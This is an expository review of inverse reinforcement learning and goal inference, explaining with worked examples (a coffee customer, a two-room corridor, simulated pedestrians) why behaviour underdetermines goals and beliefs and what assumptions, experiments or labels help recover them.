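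In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) look for a middle way between assuming nothing and assuming near-perfect rationality. They describe an agent by a list of parameters, which can include its desires, its model of the environment and any bias in how it updates its beliefs. The analyst fixes some of these by assumption and estimates the rest from behaviour. For the coffee customer, an analyst could fix the values of the two cafés and estimate her belief on B-days, or fix her belief and estimate the values. Either choice gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on what the analyst fixed.

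### Why imitation works without a goal

An exact copy of an agent's policy will score as well as the original on the agent's true reward, whatever that reward is. The copier doesn't have to decide how good each state is, whether the agent's beliefs are true, or which of its actions are mistakes, because every explanation that fits gives the same policy.

Approximate copies come with a similar guarantee. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that the copier doesn't even need to match the policy, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the vector of total amounts of each feature that policy $\pi$ accumulates on average, and let $w$ be the unknown weights. The score of the policy is $w^{\top}\mu(\pi)$, so for a copy $\hat\pi$,

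$$|w^{\top}\mu(\hat\pi)-w^{\top}\mu(\pi)|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu(\pi)\|$$

Suppose the customer cares only about how many coffees she gets from A and how many minutes she spends queuing. She averages 1.97 coffees from A and 12 minutes a day, and her imitator averages 2.03 coffees and 12.08 minutes. The two vectors are 0.1 apart. If $w$ has length at most 1, the imitator's score is within 0.1 of hers for every such $w$, including weights that reward queuing. The guarantee fails if she also cares about something other than these two quantities, such as who is behind the counter.

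Behaviour cloning needs no list of features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) cites a recent result on how fast it learns. If the class of candidate policies contains the true one and isn't too large, a standard squared distance between the agent's behaviour and the clone's shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. This distance limits how much worse than the agent the clone can score under an unknown reward. The guarantee requires the policy to have access to everything the agent's choices depend on, so it doesn't cover a clone that can't tell A-days from B-days.

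Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that some inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to imitation. One standard method looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour is closest to optimal. If the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of candidate policies, up to a constant factor, this method is equivalent to choosing the policy that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The resulting reward is a good summary of what the agent does, but nothing in the procedure makes it better than the policy for predicting what the agent would do elsewhere.

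A perfect copy of someone's behaviour includes her mistakes. If the customer avoids A because she wrongly thinks it may be closed, her imitator will avoid it too. Armstrong and Mindermann list three cases in which people want a reward function rather than a copy: when a machine has to do better than the person it learned from, when it has to work in a new environment, and when someone needs to understand its goal.

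### How much harder it is to infer the goal

An agent's goal, beliefs and planner together determine its policy, so an observer who knew all three could predict everything it does. But different combinations of the three can produce the same policy. Inferring a goal therefore requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain, which makes it harder than predicting behaviour. For the soft-optimal agent with 10 states and 4 actions, behaviour leaves 10 of 40 numbers undetermined, even if its beliefs and planner are known.

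The part of the goal that affects behaviour is not especially slow to learn. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the error in the predicted behaviour and the squared error in the estimated weights both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. But they measure error in the weights by its effect on behaviour, so errors that have no effect are not counted. In the corridor, moving reward from leaving room L to pressing "left" does not change behaviour, so recording more episodes would not help an observer tell which of the two the agent wants.

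Prediction itself requires more of this information when it has to cover new environments. The corridor's reward function has four numbers, one for each button and one for leaving from each room. Predicting the agent before the swap requires only the total advantage of pressing "left". Predicting it after the swap as well requires $D$, which shows how much of that advantage comes from the room and how much from the button. The two numbers that remain free, a constant added to both buttons and a constant added to both rooms, don't affect the agent's choice in any arrangement of the corridors.

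The same reasoning applies to the agent whose reward function has 40 numbers. Suppose an observer had to predict its policy correctly whatever effects its actions had.

- In an environment where every action leads to the same next state, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards. Predicting them requires the differences between the four rewards in each state, which is 30 numbers.
- In an environment where the agent chooses which state to stay in for good, predicting the choice requires a comparison between states. Ranking all 10 states on a common scale takes another 9 numbers.

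That makes 39 out of 40. The last is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect the agent's behaviour if episodes never end. So predicting a soft-optimal agent's behaviour in every environment is almost the same problem as finding its reward function, provided the agent knows how each environment works. Bellot and colleagues used bounds to show how little an observer may be able to predict after a change when the agent's beliefs are unknown. An unknown goal similarly limits prediction in the corridor.

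Beliefs and desires become easier to tell apart in the same way. An observer who had to predict the customer's purchases whatever the sign at café A said would need to know whether she goes to café B on some days because of a false belief or an errand.

Watching an agent in new environments does not help an observer tell its goals from its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even an observer who watched the agent in every possible environment would find that a pair and its opposite fit equally well, because the two minus signs always cancel. This doesn't matter for predicting the customer's trips to B, but someone who wants to help her has to decide whether the trips are what she wants or a habit she would be glad to lose.

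## What further assumptions or data make goals recoverable?

To find an agent's goal, an observer has to add something to the record of its behaviour, and the simplest addition is an assumption. For the soft-optimal agent with 10 states and 4 actions, behaviour leaves one number undetermined in each state. Economists often fix these numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, called an anchor action. That leaves 30 unknown rewards, and the policy supplies exactly 30 independent numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review of how the two fields infer preferences, traces this practice to earlier work, including a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

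### A known reference value

The option to leave is a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe its use for readers of serialised fiction, who can stop after any chapter. If stopping earns a reader nothing, now or later, its action value is zero, and the soft-optimal policy gives

$$V(s)=-\ln\pi(\text{stop}\mid s)$$

The share of readers who stop therefore shows how much the rest of the story is worth to them. If 10 per cent stop after chapter 1 and 40 per cent after chapter 2, the two values are 2.30 and 0.92. After chapter 1, the action value of reading on is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. With a discount factor of 0.9, later chapters contribute $0.9\times0.92=0.82$ to this, so chapter 2 itself is worth about 1.37.

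But readers may dislike abandoning a story, and more so the further they have read. If stopping lowers their utility by 1 after chapter 1 and by 3 after chapter 2, the same record implies that chapter 2 is worth 3.07. If the publisher then ended the story at chapter 2, so that readers could finish it without regret, 98 per cent of those who had read chapter 1 would read on, compared with 80 per cent under the neutral anchor. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that a wrong anchor still fits the recorded behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for new conditions may be wrong.

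Economists take this risk because they often need forecasts for conditions that nobody has observed. In one of Rawat and Rust's examples, Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long, and varied the tax so little, that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. A model of drivers' preferences could forecast the effect, but only by relying on its assumptions.

Some computer scientists assume instead that the reward depends on the state and not the action. Rawat and Rust describe one such method, by Fu and colleagues, which recovers the reward up to a constant if the environment is also deterministic. Fu and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, the robot used the learned reward to develop a crawling gait, while a robot trained by a related imitation method failed completely.

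In the corridor, these two assumptions lead to different conclusions about what the agent likes. Leaving is the only action in each room, so anchoring its reward at zero makes the rooms equally good, and the agent must like pressing "left". If the reward instead depends only on the state, the buttons are equally good, and the agent must like room L. Both conclusions fit the record but lead to different predictions about the swap.

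### Watching the agent in more than one environment

An observer who can actually swap the corridors doesn't need either assumption. Let $b$ be the extra reward for pressing "left" and $D$ the extra reward for leaving from room L. Before the swap, the agent's behaviour shows that $b+D=2$. After the swap, "left" leads to room R, so $b-D=x$, where $x$ is the logarithm of the odds that the agent presses "left". Therefore

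$$b=\frac{2+x}{2},\qquad D=\frac{2-x}{2}$$

If the agent now presses "left" 12 per cent of the time, $x$ is −2 and $D$ is 2, so it wants room L. If it still presses "left" 88 per cent of the time, $x$ is 2 and $D$ is 0, so it likes the button.

Changing the agent's patience would also distinguish the two goals, because the room's reward comes one step later than the button's. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent that wants room L would press "left" only 73 per cent of the time, while the agent that likes the button would still press it 88 per cent of the time.

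For larger problems, the formula that gives a reward for each choice of $V$ must produce the same reward in both environments:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[V_1(s')]=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[V_2(s')]$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns, the values of the 10 states in each of the two environments. At most 19 of the equations can be independent, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the behaviour. The observer can recover the reward up to that constant if and only if 19 are independent. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves an exact condition of this kind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* calls pairs of environments that meet its version of the condition "value-distinguishing", and finds that two environments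 are typically enough.

When only the discount factor differs, the equations reduce to the condition that, for every quantity that varies between states, the choice of action changes its expected next value in at least one state. The weather does not meet this condition because customers cannot affect it, so comparing a patient customer with an impatient one who has the same tastes would not show how much either values sunshine.

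Two environments that differ only slightly may satisfy the condition but help little in practice. Suppose that, instead of swapping the corridors, someone makes each button lead to the wrong room 1 per cent of the time. Then $D=50(2-x)$. With about 950 presses, the standard error would be 0.1 for $x$ and about 5 for $D$. After a full swap, the same error in $x$ would cause an error of only 0.05 in $D$.

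Extra environments also let an observer test the assumptions. Two policies supply 60 independent numbers in the larger example, but a reward known up to a constant has only 39, so the observer can use the other 21 to check whether any reward fits both policies. In the corridor, an observer could try a third arrangement in which each button leads to either room with equal probability. The log-odds of "left" should then equal $b$. If they don't, the agent may not be soft-optimal, its goal may have changed, or it may not know where the buttons lead.

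This kind of ignorance can mislead an observer who has data from only two arrangements. An agent that wants room L but hasn't noticed the swap will keep pressing "left", just as an agent that likes the button would.

The choice of environments also matters, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the observer as an experimenter who makes that choice. An experimenter who can create any dynamics can use binary search to estimate relative rewards. Suppose an agent always takes the best action and cares only about which of three rooms it reaches. The experimenter offers it a choice between its second-favourite room and a lottery over its favourite and least favourite, then adjusts the odds after each choice. After ten choices, the experimenter knows the second-favourite room's value to within about a thousandth of the gap between the values of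 the other two. The size of that gap remains unknown, because multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the agent's choices. If only some environments are available, the experimenter can learn no more than by trying them all, so the aim is to choose those that rule out the most rewards in the fewest trials.

Data from a variety of tasks is needed even when the subject cooperates. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a single task leaves a person's goal unidentified, even if the person actively tries to reduce the machine's uncertainty about it.

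### Experiments on belief

A trusted sign saying "Open today" would distinguish the two explanations of the coffee customer's B-days, because it would change her choices if she had a false belief but not if she was on an errand. The observer can't see which days are B-days, but if A puts the sign up every day, the overall share of purchases at A would be 80 per cent if she had a false belief and 66 per cent if she was on an errand. Over three weeks of purchases, these shares would differ by about two standard errors.

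An intermediate result is harder to interpret. Suppose she bought at A 55 per cent of the time on B-days. A false belief might explain her behaviour on half of those days and an errand on the other half. Or the sign might have raised her confidence that A is open from 50 to only 73 per cent. Both explanations give the same average, but only the first implies a rate of 80 per cent on some days and 30 per cent on others, so a long enough record could distinguish them.

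The sign could also change things other than her belief about A:

- It might remind her that A exists, or make it look more welcoming. A sign that says only "Good morning" would test for this. The 80 per cent rate on A-days is another check, since she was already sure on those days that A was open. If it rises, the sign is doing more than informing her.
- It might attract other customers and lengthen the queue, which would change the environment.
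- It might end the errand. The colleague may prefer B only because he thinks A is unreliable. If he sees the sign and asks for coffee from A, her purchases will change as though her own belief had been false.

A lack of response also wouldn't prove that she prefers B. She might not read or trust the sign, or she might walk to B out of habit.

A voucher could test her belief without changing it. Suppose it adds 1 to the value of a coffee at A, and she can use it only if A is open. On A-days it should raise the log-odds of choosing A by 1. On B-days, if she thinks A has a 50 per cent chance of being open, it should raise them by only 0.5, which would increase her probability of choosing A from 30 to 41 per cent. If she knows that A is open, the log-odds should rise by 1 and the probability to 54 per cent. Dividing the B-day increase in log-odds by the A-day increase therefore gives her probability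 that A is open on B-days, provided that she values the voucher equally on both types of day, which she might not if the colleague is paying.

Without experiments, recovering preferences and beliefs together is much harder than recovering either alone. With 10 states and 4 actions, an agent's beliefs about the results of its actions consist of 360 independent probabilities. Adding 40 rewards and a discount factor makes 401 unknowns, but the policy supplies only 30 numbers. Researchers usually assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which economists call "rational expectations". They can then estimate the true probabilities from data and infer the reward, as Rawat and Rust explain.

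When an agent's reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game, so winning is worth 1 and losing 0. From the directions of the players' serves, they could infer how the players believed each direction affects the chance of winning, but they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. The agent's discount factor is also unknown, though Rawat and Rust cite a result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both it and the reward.

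### A model of how the agent errs

Another remedy is to specify how often, and in what way, the agent fails to take the best action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this when they interpret one another's movements. The observer imagines how an agent would plan for each possible goal and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\,P(\text{goal}\mid\text{environment})$$

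The imagined agent is soft-optimal, with its action values multiplied by a factor $\beta$, so a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 1, so it tends to take short routes.

Suppose an agent walks around a wall that has a gap in it. Going around and going through the gap are equally long routes to goal A, but the gap is two steps shorter for goal B. With $\beta=1$, an agent heading for A would go around half the time, and one heading for B only 12 per cent of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the agent go around raises the probability of A to 0.81. For a more error-prone agent with $\beta=0.25$, the same route would raise it to only 0.57.

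Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They showed volunteers animated dots moving through simple mazes and described the dots as intelligent aliens. In one experiment, 16 people watched part of a path and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people watched complete paths to a goal and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions of four versions of the model.

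| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Judging an earlier point | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The agent may visit a subgoal first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No version fitted best in all three experiments, so people seem to make different assumptions about goals in different tasks. In the first experiment, using only the latest move did almost as well as the best version. It failed mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous but the whole path was not. For example, after an alien had gone around a wall with a gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when the alien's last few steps fitted both.

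The last experiment also shows how a prior can limit explanations. A subgoal could explain any detour, so a model that allows enough subgoals can fit every path exactly. Baker and colleagues gave goals with a subgoal a lower prior probability, so their model needed strong evidence to infer one. People likewise became confident of a subgoal when an alien made long detours through the same point from different starting places.

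These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, not how well it finds real goals. The experimenters drew the paths, so the aliens had no goals beyond the ones the experimenters had in mind. The model also assumes that the agent knows the maze, so a detour caused by a false belief would mislead the model, and probably the volunteers too.

### When the model of errors is wrong

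*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays below a chosen limit despite an error in the assumed model. They conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

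The corridor shows how this can happen in the arrangement where each button leads to the wrong room 1 per cent of the time and the agent wants room L, with $D=2$. If the agent pressed "left" one percentage point more or less often than a soft-optimal agent would, the inferred $D$ would be wrong by almost 5. More data would not help, because the error comes from the model. With a full swap, the same departure would change the inferred $D$ by only about 0.05, so varied environments also reduce the error from a slightly wrong model.

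Rare actions cause a similar problem. Suppose a customer hates a third café, C, but walks into it by mistake once in every 1,000 purchases. If she buys at A 80 per cent of the time, a soft-optimal model estimates A's advantage over C as $\ln(0.8/0.001)=6.7$, however much she hates C. If she made the mistake only once in 100,000 purchases, the estimate would be 11.3, though her behaviour would be almost identical.

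People can also depart from the standard model in systematic ways. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who walks either to a grocery shop in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, but she nearly always picks the one that starts northwards, through a park. When she sets off east, an observer whose model treats equally short routes as equally likely can't tell where she is going. An observer who knew her habit would guess that she is going to work. If she makes both trips equally often, and starts east on 5 per cent of trips to the shop and 50 per cent of trips to work, the probability that she is going to work when she starts east is 0.91.

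GRAIL learns such habits from past trips. For each candidate goal, it trains a separate policy to imitate demonstrations of an agent pursuing that goal. It then compares the start of a new path with what each policy would have done and infers the goal whose policy matches best.

Elhadad and colleagues tested this in a small grid with two goals. Their simulated agent always went north then east to one goal, and east then south to the other, although other routes were just as short. The comparison method learned the value of each action for each goal by trial and error, without data on the agent's habits. Given the first 20 to 40 per cent of a path, it had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect recognition. All three versions of GRAIL scored 1.

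A perfect score was easy here because the agent's first move revealed its goal to anyone who knew the habit. GRAIL's advantage was smaller when the agent made unnecessary turns. When the agent took shortest paths, the comparison method did better if there were few goals and very little of the path was visible. With two goals and 10 per cent of the path visible, the comparison method scored 0.80, against 0.66 to 0.73 for GRAIL.

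GRAIL also needs demonstrations already labelled with the right goal. These labels let it recognise a goal without a theory of how the agent errs, but someone has to find out the goals of the first trips another way, such as by asking. The habits may also not carry over to new conditions. If the park closed, the walker would start east on every trip to the shop, and GRAIL's learned policies would misclassify these as trips to work. Elhadad and colleagues did not test such changes.

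### A short list of candidate goals

Both GRAIL and the maze experiments give the observer a list of possible goals, which turns the problem into classification. The observer doesn't have to consider other rewards that would explain the same behaviour. In the corridor, suppose the only candidates are leaving from room L and leaving from room R, each with a reward of 2. One press of "left" is then about 7 times as likely under the first goal as under the second, and three presses in a row are about 400 times as likely.

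The list helps only if the goals on it lead to different behaviour. If it contained "leave from room L" and "press left", no number of presses before the swap would distinguish them. Longer lists also make mistakes more likely. When the agent made unnecessary turns and 30 per cent of the path was visible, the comparison method's score fell from 0.93 with two candidate goals to 0.57 with six. For the simplest version of GRAIL, it fell from 1.00 to 0.84.

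It is a more serious problem if the true goal is missing from the list. If an agent likes pressing "left" but the list contains only the two rooms, a few presses will make the observer almost certain that the agent wants room L. The observer will then confidently and wrongly predict that the agent will switch buttons after the swap. Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list with one another, so a high probability doesn't mean that any of them is right.

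Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL assumes a complete list, and suggest relaxing this assumption by detecting unfamiliar behaviour. But that would not detect the agent in the corridor, because before the swap it behaves exactly like an agent that wants room L.

### Keeping every compatible reward

An observer with no further data can keep the whole feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the record under a given model of behaviour, instead of choosing a single goal. In the corridor, this set consists of all rewards with $b+D=2$. Someone who has to act for the agent can still use the set to compare the available choices, even though it doesn't identify the goal.

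*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes three ways to act on such a set. Suppose a helper has to press a button for the agent after the swap and assumes that each of the four rewards lies between −2 and 2. Then $D$ can be anywhere from −2 to 4, and "left" is better than "right" by $2-2D$.

- A best-case method picks any compatible reward and acts as if it were true. With $\log\pi$, for example, $D$ is zero and the helper presses "left".
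- A worst-case method limits the largest possible loss. Always pressing the same button could cost the agent 6, while tossing a coin costs at most 3 on average.
- An average-case method minimises the average loss over the set. By symmetry, the average value of $D$ is 1, so both buttons are equally good.

The average-case calculation is simpler than it looks. A policy's expected score $J(\pi,r)$ is linear in the reward $r$. For weights $w(r)$ that add up to one,

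$$\int w(r)\,J(\pi,r)\,dr=J(\pi,\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\int w(r)\,r\,dr$$

So the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward $\bar r$. When the weights are equal, this average is called the centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for centroids under three common models of behaviour and give an algorithm that estimates them from recorded demonstrations.

The feasible set has no bounds of its own, so the answer still depends on how the observer limits it. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. For example, an agent that always takes the best action is in a hall with three buttons, one leading to room L and two to room R. If all its rewards are drawn at random from that range, the button to room L is best 38 per cent of the time, and each of the other two 31 per cent.

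Lazzati and Metelli instead choose a region in which every deterministic policy is equally likely beforehand. This removes the bias as they define it, but it is also an assumption. Someone who thinks agents usually care more about rooms than buttons would have reason to expect the only button that leads to room L to be best more often than either of the others.

More demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards, even if all of them make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how much worse each demonstrator does than the best policy. It keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

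Suppose two customers have the same tastes, and the observer knows that each loses at most 0.1 per coffee on average compared with always choosing the better café. The first buys at A 80 per cent of the time, so she would lose $0.2g$ per coffee if A were better by $g$, and $0.8g$ if B were better by $g$. This limits A's advantage to between −0.125 and 0.5. The second buys at A 30 per cent of the time, so she would lose $0.7g$ or $0.3g$ respectively, which limits A's advantage to between −0.333 and 0.143. Because the customers have the same tastes, both limits apply, and A's advantage must be between −0.125 and 0.143.

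Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of them is nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods that fit a single reward to all the data keep making errors that their own method avoids.

These guarantees depend on the limits being correct. If A were better by 0.3, the second customer would be losing 0.21 per coffee, and the declared limit of 0.1 would exclude the true reward. A reward that is the same for every action always stays in the set, because no behaviour is a mistake under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need another rule to choose a useful reward from those that remain.

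## Can goals be read off a representation learned from behaviour?

A context representation can't contain more information about an agent's goal than the behaviour it summarises. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $G$ be the goal, $B$ the recorded behaviour and $Z$ the representation that an encoder computes from $B$. The encoder sees only the behaviour, so the goal can affect $Z$ only through $B$, and

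$$I(G;Z)\le I(G;B)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) gives the condition for the two sides to be equal, which is that someone who knows $Z$ can learn nothing more about the goal from the behaviour.

The coffee customer's type of day can stand in for a goal. An observer who knows the three numbers behind her purchases starts each day with 0.86 bits of uncertainty about its type, and her three purchases remove 0.38 bits on average. A representation that counts her purchases at A keeps all 0.38 bits, because the order of the purchases adds no information about the type of day. One that records only whether she bought all three coffees at A keeps 0.19 bits. No representation of those purchases can hold more than 0.38 bits about the type of day, however large the network that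 produces it.

The behaviour itself may contain little information about the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that a goal affects what an agent does only through the policy it leads to. If a hundred goals lead to only two distinguishable behaviours, watching the agent reveals at most one bit about its goal. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes 6.6 bits, so at least 5.6 bits remain unknown.

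The same paper separates two reasons why behaviour may not reveal a goal. Different policies can happen to produce the same record, as when the customer buys two coffees at A and one at B, which she might do on either type of day. A longer record helps tell the policies apart. Different goals can also produce the same policy, as with the two agents in the corridor, and then a longer record doesn't help.

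### What labels can add

Processing can still make information easier to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. The vectors contain no more information than the sentences, but other programs learn from them much more easily. If the customer bought ten coffees a day, there would be 1,024 possible sequences of purchases but only 11 possible counts. Someone with a few dozen labelled days could learn what each count implies about the type of day, but would not see most of the sequences.

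Labels are examples in which someone supplies the true goal along with the behaviour. They teach a decoder, the part of a model that turns a representation into an answer, how goals and behaviour go together in the agents that supplied the examples. For a new agent with behaviour $b$, the decoder can then compare two goals by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(g_1\mid b)}{P(g_2\mid b)}=\frac{P(b\mid g_1)}{P(b\mid g_2)}\times\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

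Labels improve the estimates of every term on the right. But if both goals lead to the same behaviour, the first fraction is 1 whatever the agent does. That leaves only the second, which describes the agents in the training data rather than the new agent.

Suppose the customer buys at A with probability 0.3 both when the machine is broken and when she is on an errand, and that errands are the labelled cause of nine B-days in ten. Given a B-day, a decoder will always predict "errand" and be right 90 per cent of the time, although her purchases contain no information about the cause. The same decoder could be wrong most of the time for another customer whose machine breaks down more often.

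Even where behaviour does differ, it limits how accurate a guess can be. The best way to guess the type of day from three coffees is to say "A-day" if at least two came from A. This is right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always saying "A-day", and more labelled days would not improve on it.

Evidence from inside the agent doesn't pass through its behaviour, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

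### Pedestrians with known beliefs

Doering and colleagues built a simulated town in which a pedestrian's true goal, one of 24 destinations, is known. This makes it possible to measure how much of the goal a learned representation captures. The training data consist of 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, each of whom wrongly believes that up to five of the 24 places are closed.

The structured model estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs separately before it predicts a destination. It has three encoders. The first reads ten of the pedestrian's past walks, and the model estimates preferences from the result. The second reads five recent walks, and the model compares the two sets to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are closed. The third reads the current walk so far.

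Doering and colleagues compared it with three other neural networks:

- One saw only the current walk.
- An unlabelled context model saw the same past walks as the structured model, but had no labels for preferences or beliefs.
- A control had those labels too, but could predict the destination directly from its encoders' vectors without going through the estimates.

All of the networks learned from walks with known destinations, so even the "unlabelled" model had labels for the goal itself.

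They also tested a Bayesian planner, which is much like Baker and colleagues' model of people watching a maze. It starts from how often the pedestrian has visited each place and raises the probability of places the current walk approaches. It assumes pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which is how the simulator moves them. The table shows how often each method's first choice was the true destination on 480 new walks by the same pedestrians.

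| Share of the path visible | Current walk only | Unlabelled context model | Control with labels | Structured model | Bayesian planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 47.2% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 47.9% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time, and always naming the pedestrian's most visited place, 12 per cent.

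The bottom row shows a representation losing information that was in the record. A complete walk ends at its destination, and the planner identifies that destination 93 per cent of the time. The structured model does so only 56 per cent of the time, less often than when it was given 90 per cent of the path. Doering and colleagues attribute this drop to the encoder averaging its vectors over every step of the walk, which dilutes the final one.

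Halfway along the path, two very different methods both succeed about a third of the time, so the main limit is probably the evidence available. The planner uses preferences estimated from past visits rather than the true ones, so its score isn't a strict upper limit. The structured model slightly outperforms it when between 40 and 60 per cent of the path is visible.

The structured model's lead over the other networks is less certain than it appears from the table. At the halfway point, there were 113 of the 480 walks on which only one of the structured model and the unlabelled context model was right. The structured model was right on 63 of these and the unlabelled model on 50, a difference that could easily happen by chance. The lead was clearer on longer stretches of path and for pedestrians that the models had never seen. With the full path visible, the structured model was right on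 56.9 per cent of the new pedestrians' walks, and the unlabelled context model on 43.3 per cent. But in a separate series of runs with five random seeds per model, the control with labels averaged 25.3 per cent and the structured model 19.6. So labels for beliefs and preferences may help, but it isn't clear that forcing the prediction through them does.

### A goal predictor that barely needs beliefs

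Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the model with no belief estimate. Its accuracy at predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full model's. Removing the preference estimate instead made the predictions much worse.

Beliefs have little effect on destinations here because the pedestrians have few false ones. On average they believe that 13.5 per cent of places are closed, so most destinations would be the same if they had no false beliefs. Training a model to predict destinations therefore does little to make its belief estimates accurate. These estimates were best early in training and then got worse as the model got better at predicting destinations.

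The final estimates were poor. Doering and colleagues measured them with an F1 score, which combines the share of places marked as believed closed that really were believed closed with the share of all places believed closed that the model found. The structured model scored 33 per cent. They compare this with marking every place as open, which would score zero. Marking every place as closed is a harder baseline to beat, as it would score about 24 per cent without using any behaviour. The structured model got about 76 per cent of all its open-or-closed judgements right, but always answering "open" would get 86 per cent right.

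In another experiment, pedestrians believed that about 30 per cent of places were closed. The F1 score on test walks rose from 39 to 52 per cent. Doering and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had previously seen too few false beliefs to learn from. But the score for marking every place as closed also rose, from 24 to 46 per cent, so the change in the data may explain much of the improvement.

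When a pedestrian stops going to a place it used to visit often, the model takes this as evidence of a false belief. A pedestrian that had lost interest in the place would also stop going, so the inference is justified only because preferences in the simulator never change. Doering and colleagues therefore do not claim that beliefs and preferences are identifiable without labels.

### What editing the estimates shows

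Doering and colleagues also measured how much the prediction changed when they edited a single estimate. For example, they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone looking for food. They did this for every pair of the six categories of place, with half the path visible. The predicted probability of going to the category they had switched to rose by 34 percentage points on average when they spread the new preferences evenly over the places in that category, and by about 15 points when they used the average estimate for pedestrians who had actually been heading there.

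Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so a model that had learned this rule would have cut the probability to zero. Guessing evenly among 24 places would give each 4.2 per cent, so the true destination seems to have kept most of its probability. When Doering and colleagues accounted for many walks coming from the same pedestrian, only the effect for new pedestrians remained clearly significant.

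In a stricter test, they gave the simulated pedestrian the same new belief or preference, let it choose a destination, and checked whether the edited model had predicted that choice. The model's top prediction was correct in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data. Its top five predictions included the pedestrian's choice in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for five places picked at random. The model did best when they edited preferences in the data with more false beliefs.

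These experiments test the step from an estimated mental state to a destination, not whether the estimate was right. A model could respond perfectly to the edit "believes the library is closed" and still be unable to tell from someone's walks whether they believe it. In this study, the evidence that the model responds correctly to such edits is moderate for preferences and weak for beliefs. Only the simulator's labels make it possible to check the estimates.

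Outside a simulator, those labels need another source. Doering and colleagues suggest using people's past destinations as a stand-in for their preferences and, for beliefs, looking for people who change their route only after a public announcement of a disruption. As with the sign at café A, the evidence comes from the announcement as well as from people's behaviour.

### Characters with assigned motives

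Goals are very easy to recover in some settings. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon, a grid of 100 rooms with an exit to find. Each of the 36 character profiles paired one of four motivations (wealth, safety, speed, or wanderlust, which meant exploring as much as possible) with one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine lawful, neutral or chaotic with good, neutral or evil. These belief systems are moral outlooks, so they are closer to goals than to beliefs in the sense used here.

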